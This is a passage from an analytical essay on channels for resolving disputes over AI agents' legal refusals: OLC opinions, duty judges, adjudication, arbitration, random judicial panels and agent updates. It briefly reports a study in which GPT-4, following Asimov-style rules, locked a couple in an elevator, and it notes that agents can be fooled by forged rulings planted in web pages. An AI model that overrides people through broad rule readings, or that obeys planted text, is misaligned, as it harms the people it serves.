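Suppose an AI agent at one federal agency refuses to send tax records to another because it thinks a privacy law forbids the transfer, and the second agency insists the transfer is legal. The two agencies could ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The department's *Office of Legal Counsel* page lists disagreements between agencies among the office's typical work, along with unusually complex or important questions.

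The Office of Legal Counsel's *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010) describes the procedure. Each agency writes a memorandum and can reply to the other's. A staff lawyer and a deputy draft the opinion, and a second deputy checks it. The office wants a concrete question about a future action, and it generally avoids questions that are about to reach a court. When it rejects a plan, it tries to suggest a lawful alternative, which a court would not normally do. For example, the office might tell the agencies that the transfer would be legal if they removed the taxpayers' names.

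The procedure has no fixed deadline. Lawyers who need more time and can't get it are supposed to state in their advice that the review was limited. They give much of their advice orally or by email. Renan (2017) argues in *The Law Presidents Make* that formal, court-like opinions flourished only briefly, and that informal advice has become more prominent, with lawyers, policymakers and political leaders working closely together. Informal advice is quicker, but it gives an AI agent, or anyone who later checks the agent, less to read.

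The office is small, with about two dozen lawyers, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Small Justice Office Approves Trump’s Power Grabs* (2026). First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress, cites a count of 509 opinions from 1998 to 2012, or about 34 a year.

Nobody knows how often the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) is wrong, because courts rarely examine its opinions. *OLC's Day in Court* (Mittal, 2015) found 20 Supreme Court references to the office's opinions, memos and testimony, all made since 1980. The office had by then published more than a thousand opinions since 1934. The law professor Trevor Morrison, quoted in Columbia Law School's *The Role of Precedent in the Office of Legal Counsel* (2010), writes that the office often has the final word on issues unlikely ever to reach a court.

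### Whether the office favors its client

The office works for the president, and critics accuse it of approving whatever he wants. Their main example is a group of opinions from the early 2000s that approved harsh interrogation methods. The office withdrew the opinions after they leaked. As Mittal recounts, the law professor Bruce Ackerman considers them a symptom of deep structural problems and wants to replace the office with something more like a court. Morrison and Jack Goldsmith, who both worked there, call the opinions anomalies and say the office's traditions restrain presidents.

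The published opinions can't settle this argument because the office had kept 201 of the 509 opinions offline. Its reason for keeping some of them private is understandable. If an agency asks about a plan, learns that it is illegal and drops it, publishing the advice might discourage other agencies from asking early. But the public record therefore probably understates how often the office refuses, and critics can't count the unpublished refusals that its defenders can point to. The D.C. Circuit affirmed the dismissal of a lawsuit seeking publication of every opinion, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Making Soup from a Single Oyster?*.

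An opinion about presidential records strengthened the critics' case. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes a president's official papers public property and requires staff to preserve them. On 1 April 2026 the office concluded that the act exceeds Congress's power and intrudes on the president's. Macagnone reports in *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act* that the White House counsel told staff the next day that they no longer had to comply.

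Christopher Fonzone, who headed the office under President Biden, objected that the opinion set aside a binding Supreme Court precedent simply by calling it wrong. Law&Crime's *Biden DOJ lawyer dismantles an 'astonishing' legal conclusion* quotes him as saying he knew of no earlier opinion that had reached such a broad constitutional conclusion against precedent of that kind. Jonathan Shaub, another former lawyer at the office, told CNN that the office's lawyers had advised on the act many times and that he had never heard anyone suggest it was unconstitutional (*Trump’s DOJ tells Trump he can hold onto government docs*).

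Historians and watchdog groups sued. On 20 May, Judge John Bates, a George W. Bush appointee, found the act "likely constitutional" and ordered most White House staff to keep preserving records. The order took effect on 26 May and did not cover the president or vice president, according to CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*. White House staff had therefore worked for almost eight weeks under a reading of the law that a judge later rejected, at least provisionally.

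### When an agent disagrees with the president's lawyers

CNN's *Trump DOJ formally stakes out bold claim that presidential advisers outside government* (2026) explains that an opinion from the office controls how the executive branch views the law unless a court order contradicts it. Suppose an AI agent had been managing White House messages on 3 April and an official had told it to delete a batch. (This is only an illustration, because the White House said that nobody could delete emails or documents from its system.) An agent that deferred to the office would have deleted the messages, while one that predicted court rulings would probably have refused, because the statute and the precedent both weighed against deletion.

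O'Keefe and colleagues leave this conflict open in Question 8 of their research agenda. No court is known to have considered whether Congress could require agents that sometimes refuse to follow the president's reading of the law.

The executive branch has good reason to want a single reading of the law. If every agency's software interpreted statutes for itself, one agency might send tax records that another had refused to accept, and a model trained by a private company would in effect overrule officials accountable to voters. But if agents must accept whatever the office signs, a president can remove a legal limit on all of them with one memo. Law-following agents would then give little protection against the unlawful orders that O'Keefe and colleagues worry about most.

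A narrower rule seems easier to defend. The agent would follow the office's opinions in ordinary cases, but it would not itself take an irreversible step if the opinion contradicted a statute or a binding precedent and no court had yet ruled. An official who wanted the messages gone could still delete them by hand and answer for it later. The president's interpretation would still govern the staff, and keeping the messages for eight weeks would have been little burden. The rule works less well for a military order, where waiting can also do irreversible harm. A president might also argue that Congress can't impose even this much.

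### Judges on call

Courts in many countries keep a judge available outside normal hours. In England, a lawyer with an urgent case can reach a High Court duty judge by telephone at night or on a weekend. Lawyers typically ask the judge to stop someone from taking a child abroad, or to decide whether doctors may treat a patient who cannot consent.

The judge may have to decide after hearing only one side. The applicant's lawyer must therefore disclose facts that would help the absent party, and the order usually lasts only until both sides can attend a hearing. Similarly, in American federal courts, a temporary restraining order issued without notice to the other side expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to a longer period.

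*St George's Healthcare NHS Trust v S* (1998) shows that a hurried answer can be badly wrong. In 1996 a pregnant woman with a dangerous condition refused a caesarean section. The hospital asked a High Court judge to declare that it could operate without her consent. Nobody told the woman or her lawyer about the hearing, and the judge wrongly believed she had been in labor for 24 hours. The judge granted the declaration and the doctors operated. Two years later the Court of Appeal set the declaration aside and held that the operation had been a trespass.

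An agent's one-sided file could mislead a judge in the same way. The customer with the unfinished price list probably couldn't get such a hearing, since duty judges deal with harm that can't wait until morning. Even if she could, she would still have to pay a lawyer. The procedure would suit a dispute over an agent about to delete the only copy of some evidence.

### Construction adjudication

British builders used to wait years for courts or arbitrators to decide payment disputes, and some went bankrupt while waiting. A 1996 statute gave each party to most construction contracts the right to send a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The parties can name the adjudicator in their contract or ask a professional body to choose one. The adjudicator should be in place within seven days of a party's notice and must decide within 28 days of the referral. The party that started the case can allow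 14 more days, and both parties can agree to a longer extension.

The losing party must obey the decision immediately, even if it plans to challenge it, a rule lawyers summarize as "pay now, argue later." The decision stays in force until the parties settle or a court or arbitrator decides the dispute from scratch.

Judges enforce an adjudicator's decision even when it is mistaken. In *Bouygues v Dahl-Jensen* (2000), an adjudicator made an arithmetical error that left the wrong company owing money. The Court of Appeal held that the decision was still binding because he had answered the right question, though incorrectly. Courts generally refuse enforcement only if the adjudicator had no authority over the dispute or conducted the case in a seriously unfair way.

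The court in *Bouygues* nevertheless suspended the payment, because the company due to receive it was in liquidation and might never have been able to pay it back. "Pay now, argue later" depends on the winner being able to return what it received, which is usually possible with money. If an adjudicator wrongly told an agent that it could log in to the retailer's site, a later ruling could order compensation but could not make the login lawful.

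Surveys by King's College London have counted roughly 2,000 referrals a year. Each side normally pays its own lawyers, and the adjudicator decides how the sides split the adjudication fee. An industry procedure for small claims, launched in 2020, set that fee at £2,000 to £6,000 for disputes worth up to £50,000. That is far less than a lawsuit costs, but still too much to spend on one price list unless the list is very valuable.

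### Emergency arbitrators

Companies that agree to arbitrate may need an order before they have chosen their arbitrators. The main arbitration institutions will appoint an emergency arbitrator within a day or two. The Stockholm institution's rules call for a decision within five days of the referral. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) introduced its procedure in 2012, with a 15-day limit and a $40,000 charge. Under rules that took effect in 2025, Singapore's arbitration centre also allows a protective order within 24 hours, before the other side has been told.

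The parties promise in advance to obey the emergency arbitrator's order, but the full tribunal can later change or cancel it. Applications to the ICC for an emergency arbitrator are uncommon. The first 80, which the ICC reviewed in 2019, took about six years to accumulate.

An Indian dispute shows that such an order can be hard to enforce. In October 2020 Amazon asked the Singapore centre to stop the Indian company Future Retail from selling its shops to a rival, Reliance. An emergency arbitrator barred the sale 20 days later. Future refused to comply, and India's Supreme Court did not confirm that the order was enforceable until August 2021, more than nine months after it was issued. Early in 2022 Reliance still took over hundreds of the shops through their leases.

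Emergency arbitration could suit two companies whose AI agents trade with each other, since they can write it into their contract. The retailer and the customer have probably not agreed to anything similar. The table compares the human models:

| | Time to an answer | Cost | Cases | How long the answer lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Legal Counsel | No fixed deadline | No fee to agencies | About 34 opinions a year, 1998–2012 | Until the office withdraws it or a court rules otherwise |
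| Duty judge | Hours | Court fee and lawyers | No reliable count | Usually until both sides attend a hearing |
| UK construction adjudication | 28 days from referral, often extended | Own lawyers and a share of the adjudicator's fee | Roughly 2,000 a year | Until a court, arbitrator or settlement replaces it |
| Emergency arbitrator | 1 to 15 days | $40,000 at the ICC, plus lawyers | 80 at the ICC in about six years | Until the full tribunal changes it |

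No reversal rate from these models could serve as the error rate in the earlier formula. The losing side in an adjudication often pays because further proceedings would cost too much, so an unchallenged decision may still be wrong. A tribunal may also change an emergency order because of new evidence, even though the order was sensible when the arbitrator made it.

### Arbitration with AI

The closest working product is the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, which it began offering in November 2025. It handles construction disputes argued entirely on paper, and both parties must agree to use it. The software summarizes each side's claims, and the parties can correct the summary. The software then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and can change before issuing it.

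This product uses AI to settle disputes between people and companies. A customer and a deployer could probably use something like it for a dispute over a fee, though it was not built to decide whether an agent's refusal was justified. Letting the parties correct the summary is a useful safeguard, because many of the agents' errors in the copyright study came from missing or confusing facts.

*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that human dispute resolution is too slow for AI agents that act continuously. The paper recommends decentralized adjudication modeled on Kleros, an online service that assigns disputes to randomly drawn jurors. Kleros already operates with human jurors, but its use for disputes among AI agents at machine speed remains a proposal, and the paper reports no trial of it.

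Kleros jurors deposit digital tokens to take part. Those who vote with the majority earn a reward, and those who don't can lose part of their deposit. The system therefore pays each juror to predict how the others will vote. If most jurors can recognize the right answer, this should reward careful work. But on a difficult point of hacking law, a juror who found an obscure but decisive precedent might do better to ignore it if most of the others had missed it.

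Chaffer and colleagues describe an early test in which users submitted pictures of dogs for a list. Kleros offered a bounty to anyone who could get a picture accepted that clearly showed something other than a dog. A user called Ricky submitted a picture of a white cat in snow, photographed at an angle, and nobody challenged it in time. When he claimed the bounty, Kleros replied that the picture did not show the cat clearly enough. The jurors agreed, though Chaffer and colleagues write that the picture was unambiguously of a cat.

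The paper presents the case as a good example of people settling what a vague standard means. The case also has a weakness, because Kleros was a party to the dispute, and its own jurors decided it while holding tokens whose value depended on Kleros. A similar service for AI agents should not hear claims against the company that runs it.

The same paper proposes a calculation that an agent could run before it acts. Someone first encodes the planned action and the legal rule as sets of features. The agent then divides the number of features they share by the number that appear in either set:

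overlap = (features in both sets) / (features in either set)

If an action and a forbidden pattern have four features each and share three, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. The paper first says that the agent has broken the rule if its overlap with a restriction exceeds a threshold. It then describes the overlap as a comparison with lawful conduct, which is the opposite test, and recommends a threshold of 1 where compliance must be total. Under the first test, a threshold of 1 would clear any action, including the one in this example, because the overlap can never be more than 1.

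Even a corrected version of the check wouldn't settle the dispute over the login, because someone would first have to decide whether "without authorization" belongs among the login's features, which is what the customer and the agent disagree about. The paper says the check assumes a stable set of laws, so it would suit a fixed speed limit better than a statute that a court had just reinterpreted.

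### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

An AI adjudicator could answer in seconds for a few dollars, but it might repeat the error it was supposed to catch. Suppose the agent and the adjudicator each answer the same 1,000 legal questions with 95 percent accuracy, so each gets 50 wrong. If 40 of those are the same questions, the adjudicator could miss most of the agent's errors.

Suppose customers dispute 80 answers, 40 wrong and 40 right. A reviewer whose errors were unrelated to the agent's would decide about 76 of them correctly. A reviewer that shares most of the agent's mistakes would confirm 32 of the 40 wrong answers and almost all of the right ones, so it would decide about 48 correctly. Its accuracy falls from 95 percent to about 60 percent because the questions that both models get wrong are overrepresented in disputes. A service should therefore test an AI adjudicator on real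 disputes rather than rely on its score on a legal exam.

Using another developer's model would help only if it made different mistakes, and it might not if both models learned from similar texts. Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that legal doctrine could become more centralized and brittle as AI agents take on legal roles.

The objection is weaker when the agent's mistake was about facts. If the agent never found the retailer's permission letter, even an identical model could give the right answer once the customer supplied it. Hearing from the retailer would also help fill in missing facts, and the retailer's lawyer might point out a reading of the statute that both models had missed.

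A human reviewer could catch misreadings of the law if she has time to disagree. Someone who must review 200 draft answers a day will probably approve nearly all of them. The service could have people answer a random sample of the questions without seeing the AI's drafts, then compare the results. It should send novel questions straight to a lawyer.

### Designing a service for AI agents

A deployer that chose and paid its own reviewers would soon learn which ones tended to agree with it, and the reviewers would know that. The Office of Legal Counsel advises the president without charging a fee, but it faces a similar suspicion of bias because the president also chooses its head. It would be better for a court or professional body to appoint reviewers for fixed terms and assign each case at random. All deployers could pay a levy toward the cost, whether or not they had disputes, and a modest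 fee for each case would discourage trivial ones.

A fee that sounds high could still be worth paying. In the retailer example, where the login has a 70 percent chance of being lawful, paying $3,000 for an answer that arrived in time would leave the customer $2,900 better off if the service were wrong 5 percent of the time, and $700 better off if it were wrong 15 percent of the time. These figures assume that the retailer also has to accept the answer.

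A retailer would have to accept the service's decisions only if it had agreed to or a statute required it. British construction firms can't opt out of adjudication because Parliament wrote the right to it into their contracts. A legislature could do the same for large online retailers and the companies that supply agents. Without such a law, the service might begin with retailers that volunteer, perhaps because they prefer a predictable rule on automated logins to arguing with each customer.

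The service should hear both sides even when it has only two days. It could send the retailer the question at once and allow 24 hours for a reply. If the retailer didn't respond, a lawyer on the service's staff could argue the retailer's side. The service's answer could then expire after 14 days, like an American court order made without notice. The mistake in the caesarean case might have been discovered if someone had phoned the patient's lawyer.

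Reasons matter more for AI agents than for builders. Adjudicators' decisions in building disputes are normally private, so outsiders learn little about the law from the 2,000 made each year. The service could give a short answer immediately and publish fuller reasons within a week, leaving out names, passwords and business plans. It should publish its refusals as well as permissions, since otherwise nobody could tell whether it favored the deployers that fund it.

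A provisional answer is most useful when someone can later correct a mistake. The service could make binding decisions on refunds, fees and reversible steps, and tell the agent to delay irreversible ones until a judge had ruled. It could not guarantee the customer protection from prosecution. Only a legislature could do that, for example by creating a defense for people who describe the facts honestly and follow the service's answer.

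Courts should be able to decide the legal question without deferring to the service. When Mittal wrote, only one Supreme Court majority had explicitly deferred to an Office of Legal Counsel opinion under the usual tests. Until a court decides the question, judges could enforce the service's answer as they enforce an adjudicator's decision, so that the losing side couldn't escape it simply by suing.

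When an AI agent works for the government, someone outside the government must also know there is an answer to challenge. The historians could sue over presidential records because the opinion was public. If an agent had relied on a secret opinion to delete the same records, the historians would probably have learned about it too late. A service that advises government agencies could send its classified answers to a court or a congressional committee on the day it issues them.

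## Applying a ruling to every copy of an agent

A court ruling normally spreads slowly. The parties must obey it, and other people learn of it through lawyers, news reports and later cases. A developer could load the ruling into a widely used model overnight, and millions of agents might act differently the next morning. Customers would benefit at once if the ruling were correct, but a mistaken or misread ruling would spread just as fast.

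Suppose the customer sues the retailer, which has sued other people who used agents. A federal trial judge in California declares that her logins do not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The judge relies on the facts that the account is hers, that the agent runs on her own computer and logs in once a day, and that the retailer has never written to her to object. The deployer must then decide what its agents should do for her and for everyone else. The steps for deciding this are based mostly on analogies with how lawyers check cases and how software companies manage updates.

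### Authenticity and scope

The deployer should first confirm that the ruling is real. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and people have forged court orders to persuade search engines to drop web pages. Agents can be fooled the same way by a web page or a customer's message containing text that looks like a ruling. The deployer should get the ruling from the court's docket, check that the case number, judge and date match, and look for later orders that suspend or amend it. An agent that comes across an unfamiliar ruling during a task can send it to the deployer to check, but shouldn't treat it as permission.

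The next step is to work out whom the ruling covers, where, on what facts and for how long. This declaration binds only the customer and the retailer. Other judges, even in California, don't have to follow it. It depends on the facts the judge relied on, and the retailer has 30 days to appeal.

For other customers, the ruling is only evidence of what the law is. In the earlier example, the agent thought a login was 70 percent likely to be lawful, and acting was better than refusing only if that likelihood was above about 83 percent. If a ruling like this one matches what other courts would decide 80 percent of the time, the agent's estimate should rise to about 90 percent, which is enough to go ahead. If it matches only 65 percent of the time, the estimate should rise to 81 percent, and the agent should still refuse.

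An agent would read the ruling too broadly if it concluded that customers may always lend an agent their passwords. It might then log in for a man whose retailer sent him a warning letter last week, although the judge relied on the absence of any letter. It would read the ruling too narrowly if it refused to log in because the customer had replaced the laptop described in the judge's opinion. Someone has to read the judge's reasons as well as the order to see which facts the ruling depends on.

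### How models read written rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case of broad reading. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a virus lockdown, GPT-4 decided to lock them in.

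In a more systematic test, the researchers then turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution into rules and asked five open-weights models whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. All five models tended to read the rules broadly, though this tendency varied by rule.

The researchers measured disagreement with entropy. If a share p of the models answer yes and the rest answer no, the entropy in bits is:

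−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The disagreement score is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. On the five most disputed rules, average disagreement was at or near its highest when the prompt named no method of interpretation. Telling every model to use the same method, such as a narrow reading or one of several traditional legal canons, usually reduced disagreement, but the methods that helped varied by rule.

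These were vague rules about conversations, and a court ruling is usually more specific. Models can also agree on a wrong reading. Still, the tendency toward broad readings is a reason for care. An agent that reads a prohibition broadly could refuse too much, and one that reads a permission broadly could do things that nobody has permitted.

The deployer should therefore write the limits into the instruction. For example, it could tell the agent that this customer's daily logins to this retailer from her own computer do not violate the anti-hacking law. The instruction could also require the agent to check for an objection before each login, and to stop and tell her if it finds one. Telling the agent to check for objections may work better than giving it the judge's opinion. In the earlier studies, a reminder to respect copyright changed agents' behavior much more than the text of EU legislation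 did. He and colleagues also had a model rewrite unclear rules to reduce disagreement about what they meant. A deployer could do this with a draft instruction, as long as a lawyer checked that the new wording still matched the ruling.

Kolt and colleagues list several places where the instruction can go: training data, the model's standing prompt, filters on what it may do, and legal databases it can search. They note that changing a model's training may cost far more than changing a prompt or a filter. A ruling that binds one customer and may not survive an appeal belongs in a database or in that customer's account settings, where the deployer can delete it. Training is more suitable for settled law. The developer of an open-weights model can't update copies that people have already downloaded, so even a settled rule will not reach every copy.

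### Testing, logging and reversing the change

Before releasing the change, the deployer should try requests inside the ruling's scope, just outside it and far away from it:

| Test request | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The customer's daily login from her new laptop | Log in |
| Her login after the retailer has sent an objection | Stop and tell her |
| Her login from the deployer's server | Stop and tell her |
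| Another customer's login on the same facts | Follow the deployer's policy on rulings that are only persuasive |
| A login to her neighbor's account with a guessed password | Refuse |
| A request to choose a picture for a website | Act as it did before the change |

The last test looks for side effects. Kolt and colleagues point out that developers will have to update tests as the law changes. For example, an old test that counted the customer's login as a violation would now mark the correct behavior as a failure. The same model can act differently from one run to the next, so the deployer should run each test many times.

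The log should contain the ruling, the instruction, the model version, the test results and the name of the person who approved the change. It should also list the tasks that relied on the ruling, so that the deployer can find and warn the affected customers if a higher court overturns it.

Deleting the instruction may not be enough to reverse the change. If an appeals court holds that the logins are illegal, the agent needs a new instruction to refuse them. If it instead dismisses the case because the customer and the retailer had no real dispute, the question is open again and the agent should go back to its earlier estimate.

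Someone also has to notice that a higher court has acted, and models are not reliable enough to do this alone. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 instances of the US Supreme Court overruling its own decisions. Each model received the full text of the later opinion and had to name the case or cases it overruled. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a complete answer 73 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did 71 percent of the time. Some wrong answers named a case that the opinion merely mentioned, or only one of two cases it overruled.

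When Zhang and colleagues named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier, GPT-5 wrongly answered no in 55 of the 236 instances, and Gemini answered that it didn't know in 131. These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better. A deployer doesn't have to rely on language models for this, because lawyers already use commercial services that flag overturned decisions.

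### One judge and every agent

The California judge in the example has power over only two parties. In Question 9 of their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues warn that one district judge's mistakes could spread to all law-following agents, and they expect judges to face more pressure to shape agents' behavior as the agents do more important things.

American law limits this danger. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably cannot issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. It left open whether a judge may set aside a federal agency's rule for everyone. But a developer could create the same problem by applying a trial judge's ruling to every copy of its agent because a single national rule is simpler to maintain. The agents would then follow the ruling even in places where courts are not bound by it.

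If one ruling could change millions of agents, companies would try to choose the judge, as they already do in other fields. The American Bar Association (ABA, 2023) reports that patent filings in Waco, Texas, rose from five in 2016–2017 to nearly 1,000 in 2019–2020. Other scholars attribute the rise to patent owners seeking out the one judge who sat there. In July 2022 the court began assigning new Waco patent cases at random among twelve judges.

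One judge's ruling can also cover the whole country. *District Court Reform*, a Harvard Law Review chapter that O'Keefe and colleagues cite for their own proposal, opens with a 2022 lawsuit in Texas. Antiabortion doctors and organizations asked a federal judge to make the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdraw its two-decade-old approval of the abortion drug mifepristone. On 7 April 2023 the judge suspended the approval. The Supreme Court put his order on hold two weeks later, and in 2024 it held that the plaintiffs had no right to sue. If pharmacies had used AI agents that loaded the order the day he issued it, the agents might have stopped buying the drug nationwide because of an order that never took effect.

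### A randomly drawn panel

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that disputes about the law governing AI agents go first to a panel of district judges drawn at random from around the country. They take the idea from certain election cases, which Congress sends to three judges because the rulings need, in a phrase they quote, "an unusual degree of public acceptance."

Congress used three-judge courts for certain antitrust and railroad cases before using them to restrain single judges. Karst, in *Three-Judge Court*, explains that a 1908 Supreme Court decision let one federal judge block a state's entire legislative program. In 1910 Congress required three judges for certain orders against state officers and allowed a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. The U.S. Congress (1976) repealed two of the broadest requirements, partly because the appeals burdened the Supreme Court. Three-judge courts still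 hear disputes over how states draw electoral districts, and a few other cases.

For the election courts, the chief judge of the regional appeals court picks the other two judges under the statute reprinted in *Three-Judge Courts (Section 2284)*. A national lottery would remove that discretion, but it would need a procedure that outsiders could check. Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, question the common assumption that appeals courts form their panels at random.

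Suppose one judge in ten holds an eccentric view of the anti-hacking law. A company that can choose its judge can get that view every time. If the court assigns a single judge at random, the chance falls to 10 percent. With a panel of three randomly assigned judges who decide by majority, it falls to 2.8 percent. Most of the improvement in this example comes from random assignment rather than from the extra judges.

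*An Overlooked Footnote in Trump v. CASA* (2026) favors such a lottery for lawsuits against federal agencies. When several parties appeal the same agency decision in different regions, a judicial panel already picks one appeals court at random, and the article would extend this practice to trial courts. That would cost less than having three judges hear each case, but it would leave each ruling to one judge.

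Three judges also take longer to schedule than one. Three-judge cases once had priority over other business, but Congress dropped that rule in 1984, according to the statutory notes on CustomsMobile. A direct appeal to the Supreme Court could still save time later. The law professor Josh Blackman told The Washington Times (2025) that three-judge rulings would force the Court to take up national issues, and that it should decide them "sooner rather than later."

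*Bilateral Judicial Reform* (Blackman, 2025) proposes letting a single judge grant urgent relief to the named parties for up to seven days and sending requests for longer orders against the government to a randomly selected panel. Something similar could work for agents. One judge could give the customer and the retailer a quick ruling, and the developer would wait for a panel to rule before changing what its agents do for everyone else.

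Congress would probably have to create the panel. McConnell (2025), in *Single-Minded Criticism of Single-Judge Divisions*, attacks the judiciary's policymaking body for trying to introduce random assignment without Congress's consent.

### Letting courts disagree

A national panel would also settle questions early, which is not always an advantage. A Lawfare article on bills to limit nationwide injunctions raises concerns about the "premature nationalization of contested questions." When courts in several regions decide a question separately, later judges can see how the earlier rulings worked out. The Supreme Court often waits for those courts to disagree before it takes a case.

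Obedient agents could end this process too soon. If every agent stopped logging in after the first ruling against the practice, retailers would have nobody to sue. Other courts would then hear the question only if a customer paid for a lawsuit seeking a declaratory judgment.

Agents could also make it easier to live with rules that differ by region. A national company would struggle to train its staff in a different rule for each region, but an agent could use location data to look up the local law, as Kolt and colleagues suggest, although the customer, the retailer and the server may all be in different places. A few years of regional differences over price lists would do little harm. Such differences would be harder to accept if agents helped decide who may vote or whom the police arrest, so an early national panel seems more justified in those cases.

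### When two rulings conflict

On the day of the Texas ruling on mifepristone, a federal judge in Washington State ordered the FDA not to reduce the drug's availability in 17 states and the District of Columbia. An agent buying medicines for a pharmacy would have found two conflicting rulings.

An agent facing rulings that seem to conflict should check whether they really do. They may concern different facts or different statutes, as the two courts' decisions about Anthropic partly did. If the conflict is real, ordinary legal rules often resolve it. A higher court prevails over a lower one in the same system, and a ruling binding where the dispute arises prevails over one from elsewhere.

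Some conflicts will remain. For example, the customer may live in California while the retailer and its servers are in Virginia, and the appeals courts for the two regions may disagree. If one court permits the login and the other forbids it, the agent could protect the customer by following the stricter ruling. This fails if one court requires what the other forbids. Following the stricter ruling as a general policy would also bring back the single-judge problem, because the strictest judge in the country would set the rule for every agent.

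A lower court's ruling normally stays in force during an appeal unless a court suspends it. The agent can follow the ruling provisionally and delay only irreversible steps. The customer with the declaration could keep collecting prices, but the agent should warn her that the retailer might bring a claim over those logins if it wins the appeal.

Kolt and colleagues suggest that legislators, courts, developers or users could choose which jurisdiction's law applies. The same four groups could also choose between conflicting rulings. Users would tend to pick the more permissive ruling, and developers the one that lowers their own legal risk. If each agent chose for itself, the result could depend on which AI product the customer had bought, since different models interpret the same rule differently. A legislature is in the best position to write a tie-breaking rule because it answers to both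 customers and retailers. Until it does, a deployer could publish its own rule in advance and have a lawyer apply it to new conflicts. An agent that refuses a request because rulings conflict should tell the customer why, since she may want to ask a court to resolve the conflict.

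## Comparing the channels with the agent's own judgment

An external channel has to offer something the agent can't, such as an answer that binds the retailer, because the agent's own judgment is instant and almost free. The table gives one working example of each channel. Only the first row concerns AI agents, and the rest are analogies.

| | Time to an answer | Cost to the applicant | Yearly capacity | Binding force | Who is heard |
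|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own judgment | Seconds | Almost nothing | No practical limit | None on anyone else | The principal |
| Advisory opinion (US health inspector general) | 60 days after acceptance, often longer | $5,000 to $10,000 or more, plus lawyers | 21 opinions by late November 2026 | Binds the health department and protects the applicant | The applicant |
| Declaratory judgment (US federal court) | About 7 to 34 months | Around $100,000 | 271,802 new civil suits of every kind | Binds the parties | Both parties |
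| Ombuds office or settlement body (Appeals Centre Europe) | 65 days on average | Nothing or a small fee | 2,907 decisions on the substance | Binds neither side | The user, and the platform if it replies |
| Legal-review service (UK construction adjudication) | 28 days, often extended | Own lawyers and a share of the adjudicator's fee | Roughly 2,000 decisions | Binds both sides until a court decides | Both parties |

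The number of lawsuits comes from the U.S. Courts' *National Judicial Caseload Profile* and covers one recent year. It shows the size of the court system, which has little room for extra cases. Nearly all of the $100,000 goes to lawyers, since the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana charges $405 to file a civil suit.

### How many disputes the channels could handle

As an illustration, suppose AI agents carry out a million tasks a day and one task in 10,000 leads to a dispute. That makes 100 disputes a day, or 36,500 a year. The next table compares this total with what existing bodies produce and shows how many disputes people would have to settle by grouping similar cases or following an earlier ruling.

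| | Answers a year | Share of disputes answered one by one | Share left for grouping or precedent | Disputes each answer must settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health inspector general | 21 | 0.06% | 99.94% | 1,738 |
| Office of Legal Counsel | 34 | 0.09% | 99.91% | 1,074 |
| UK construction adjudication | 2,000 | 5.5% | 94.5% | 18 |
| Federal courts, if agent disputes equaled 1% of civil suits | 2,718 | 7.4% | 92.6% | 13 |
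| Appeals Centre Europe, on the substance | 2,907 | 8.0% | 92.0% | 13 |
| US customs rulings | 10,000–15,000 | 27–41% | 59–73% | 2 to 4 |

These shares are overestimates, because every body except the courts would have to abandon its present work to reach them. HHS-OIG's *Browse Advisory Opinions* lists 483 opinions in total, which is less than five days' worth of disputes at this rate.

The waiting times in the first table would also be much longer at such a volume. A service that received 36,500 disputes and answered 2,000 would end its first year with a backlog that would take more than 17 years to clear at that rate. Backlogs also grow when a body stops working. The Federal Election Commission's backlog of enforcement cases rose from 154 to 307 in a year without a quorum, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026).

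Grouping disputes could settle most of them if the same questions keep coming up. In the British insurance case, judges interpreted 21 types of policy for about 370,000 policyholders, or roughly 17,600 for each type. Suppose 200 recurring questions account for 90 percent of the agents' disputes. Two hundred rulings would then settle 32,850 disputes a year. Someone would have to examine the other 3,650 individually, or ten a day, which is still more than British construction adjudicators decide.

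A ruling on whether a password holder may send an agent to log in can cover thousands of customers, but it can't establish whether a particular retailer wrote to a particular customer. People who didn't ask for the ruling also need a legal right to rely on it. The election commission's opinions give them that right, but the health inspector general's opinions don't.

Existing bodies are small because they were set up for other work, and a new one could be larger. If each reviewer settled four disputes a day for 220 days a year, about 42 reviewers could settle all 36,500 disputes a year. At $500 a dispute, the service would cost $18.25 million a year, or five cents for each of the 365 million tasks. Hard questions would cost much more than $500, but a levy of about five cents a task seems affordable.

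### Five tests of legitimacy

The agent may be right that the login is a crime, but the customer and the retailer have no particular reason to treat its opinion as final. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes the legitimacy of an outcome from the legitimacy of the procedure and of the wider structure, including who sets the standards. Its example is hiring software that recommends the same proportion of applicants from each group but gives applicants no way to correct a result.

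For a disputed refusal, five tests seem most useful:

- Did the law or the parties give the decision-maker authority to decide?
- Is it independent of the agent, the principal and the developer, and free of a stake in the answer?
- Does it hear both sides?
- Does it publish its reasons?
- Can the loser appeal or have a court look again?

These scores are judgments about the same five examples:

| | Authority | Independence | Both sides heard | Public reasons | Appeal |
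|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own judgment | No | No | No | No | No |
| Advisory opinion | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
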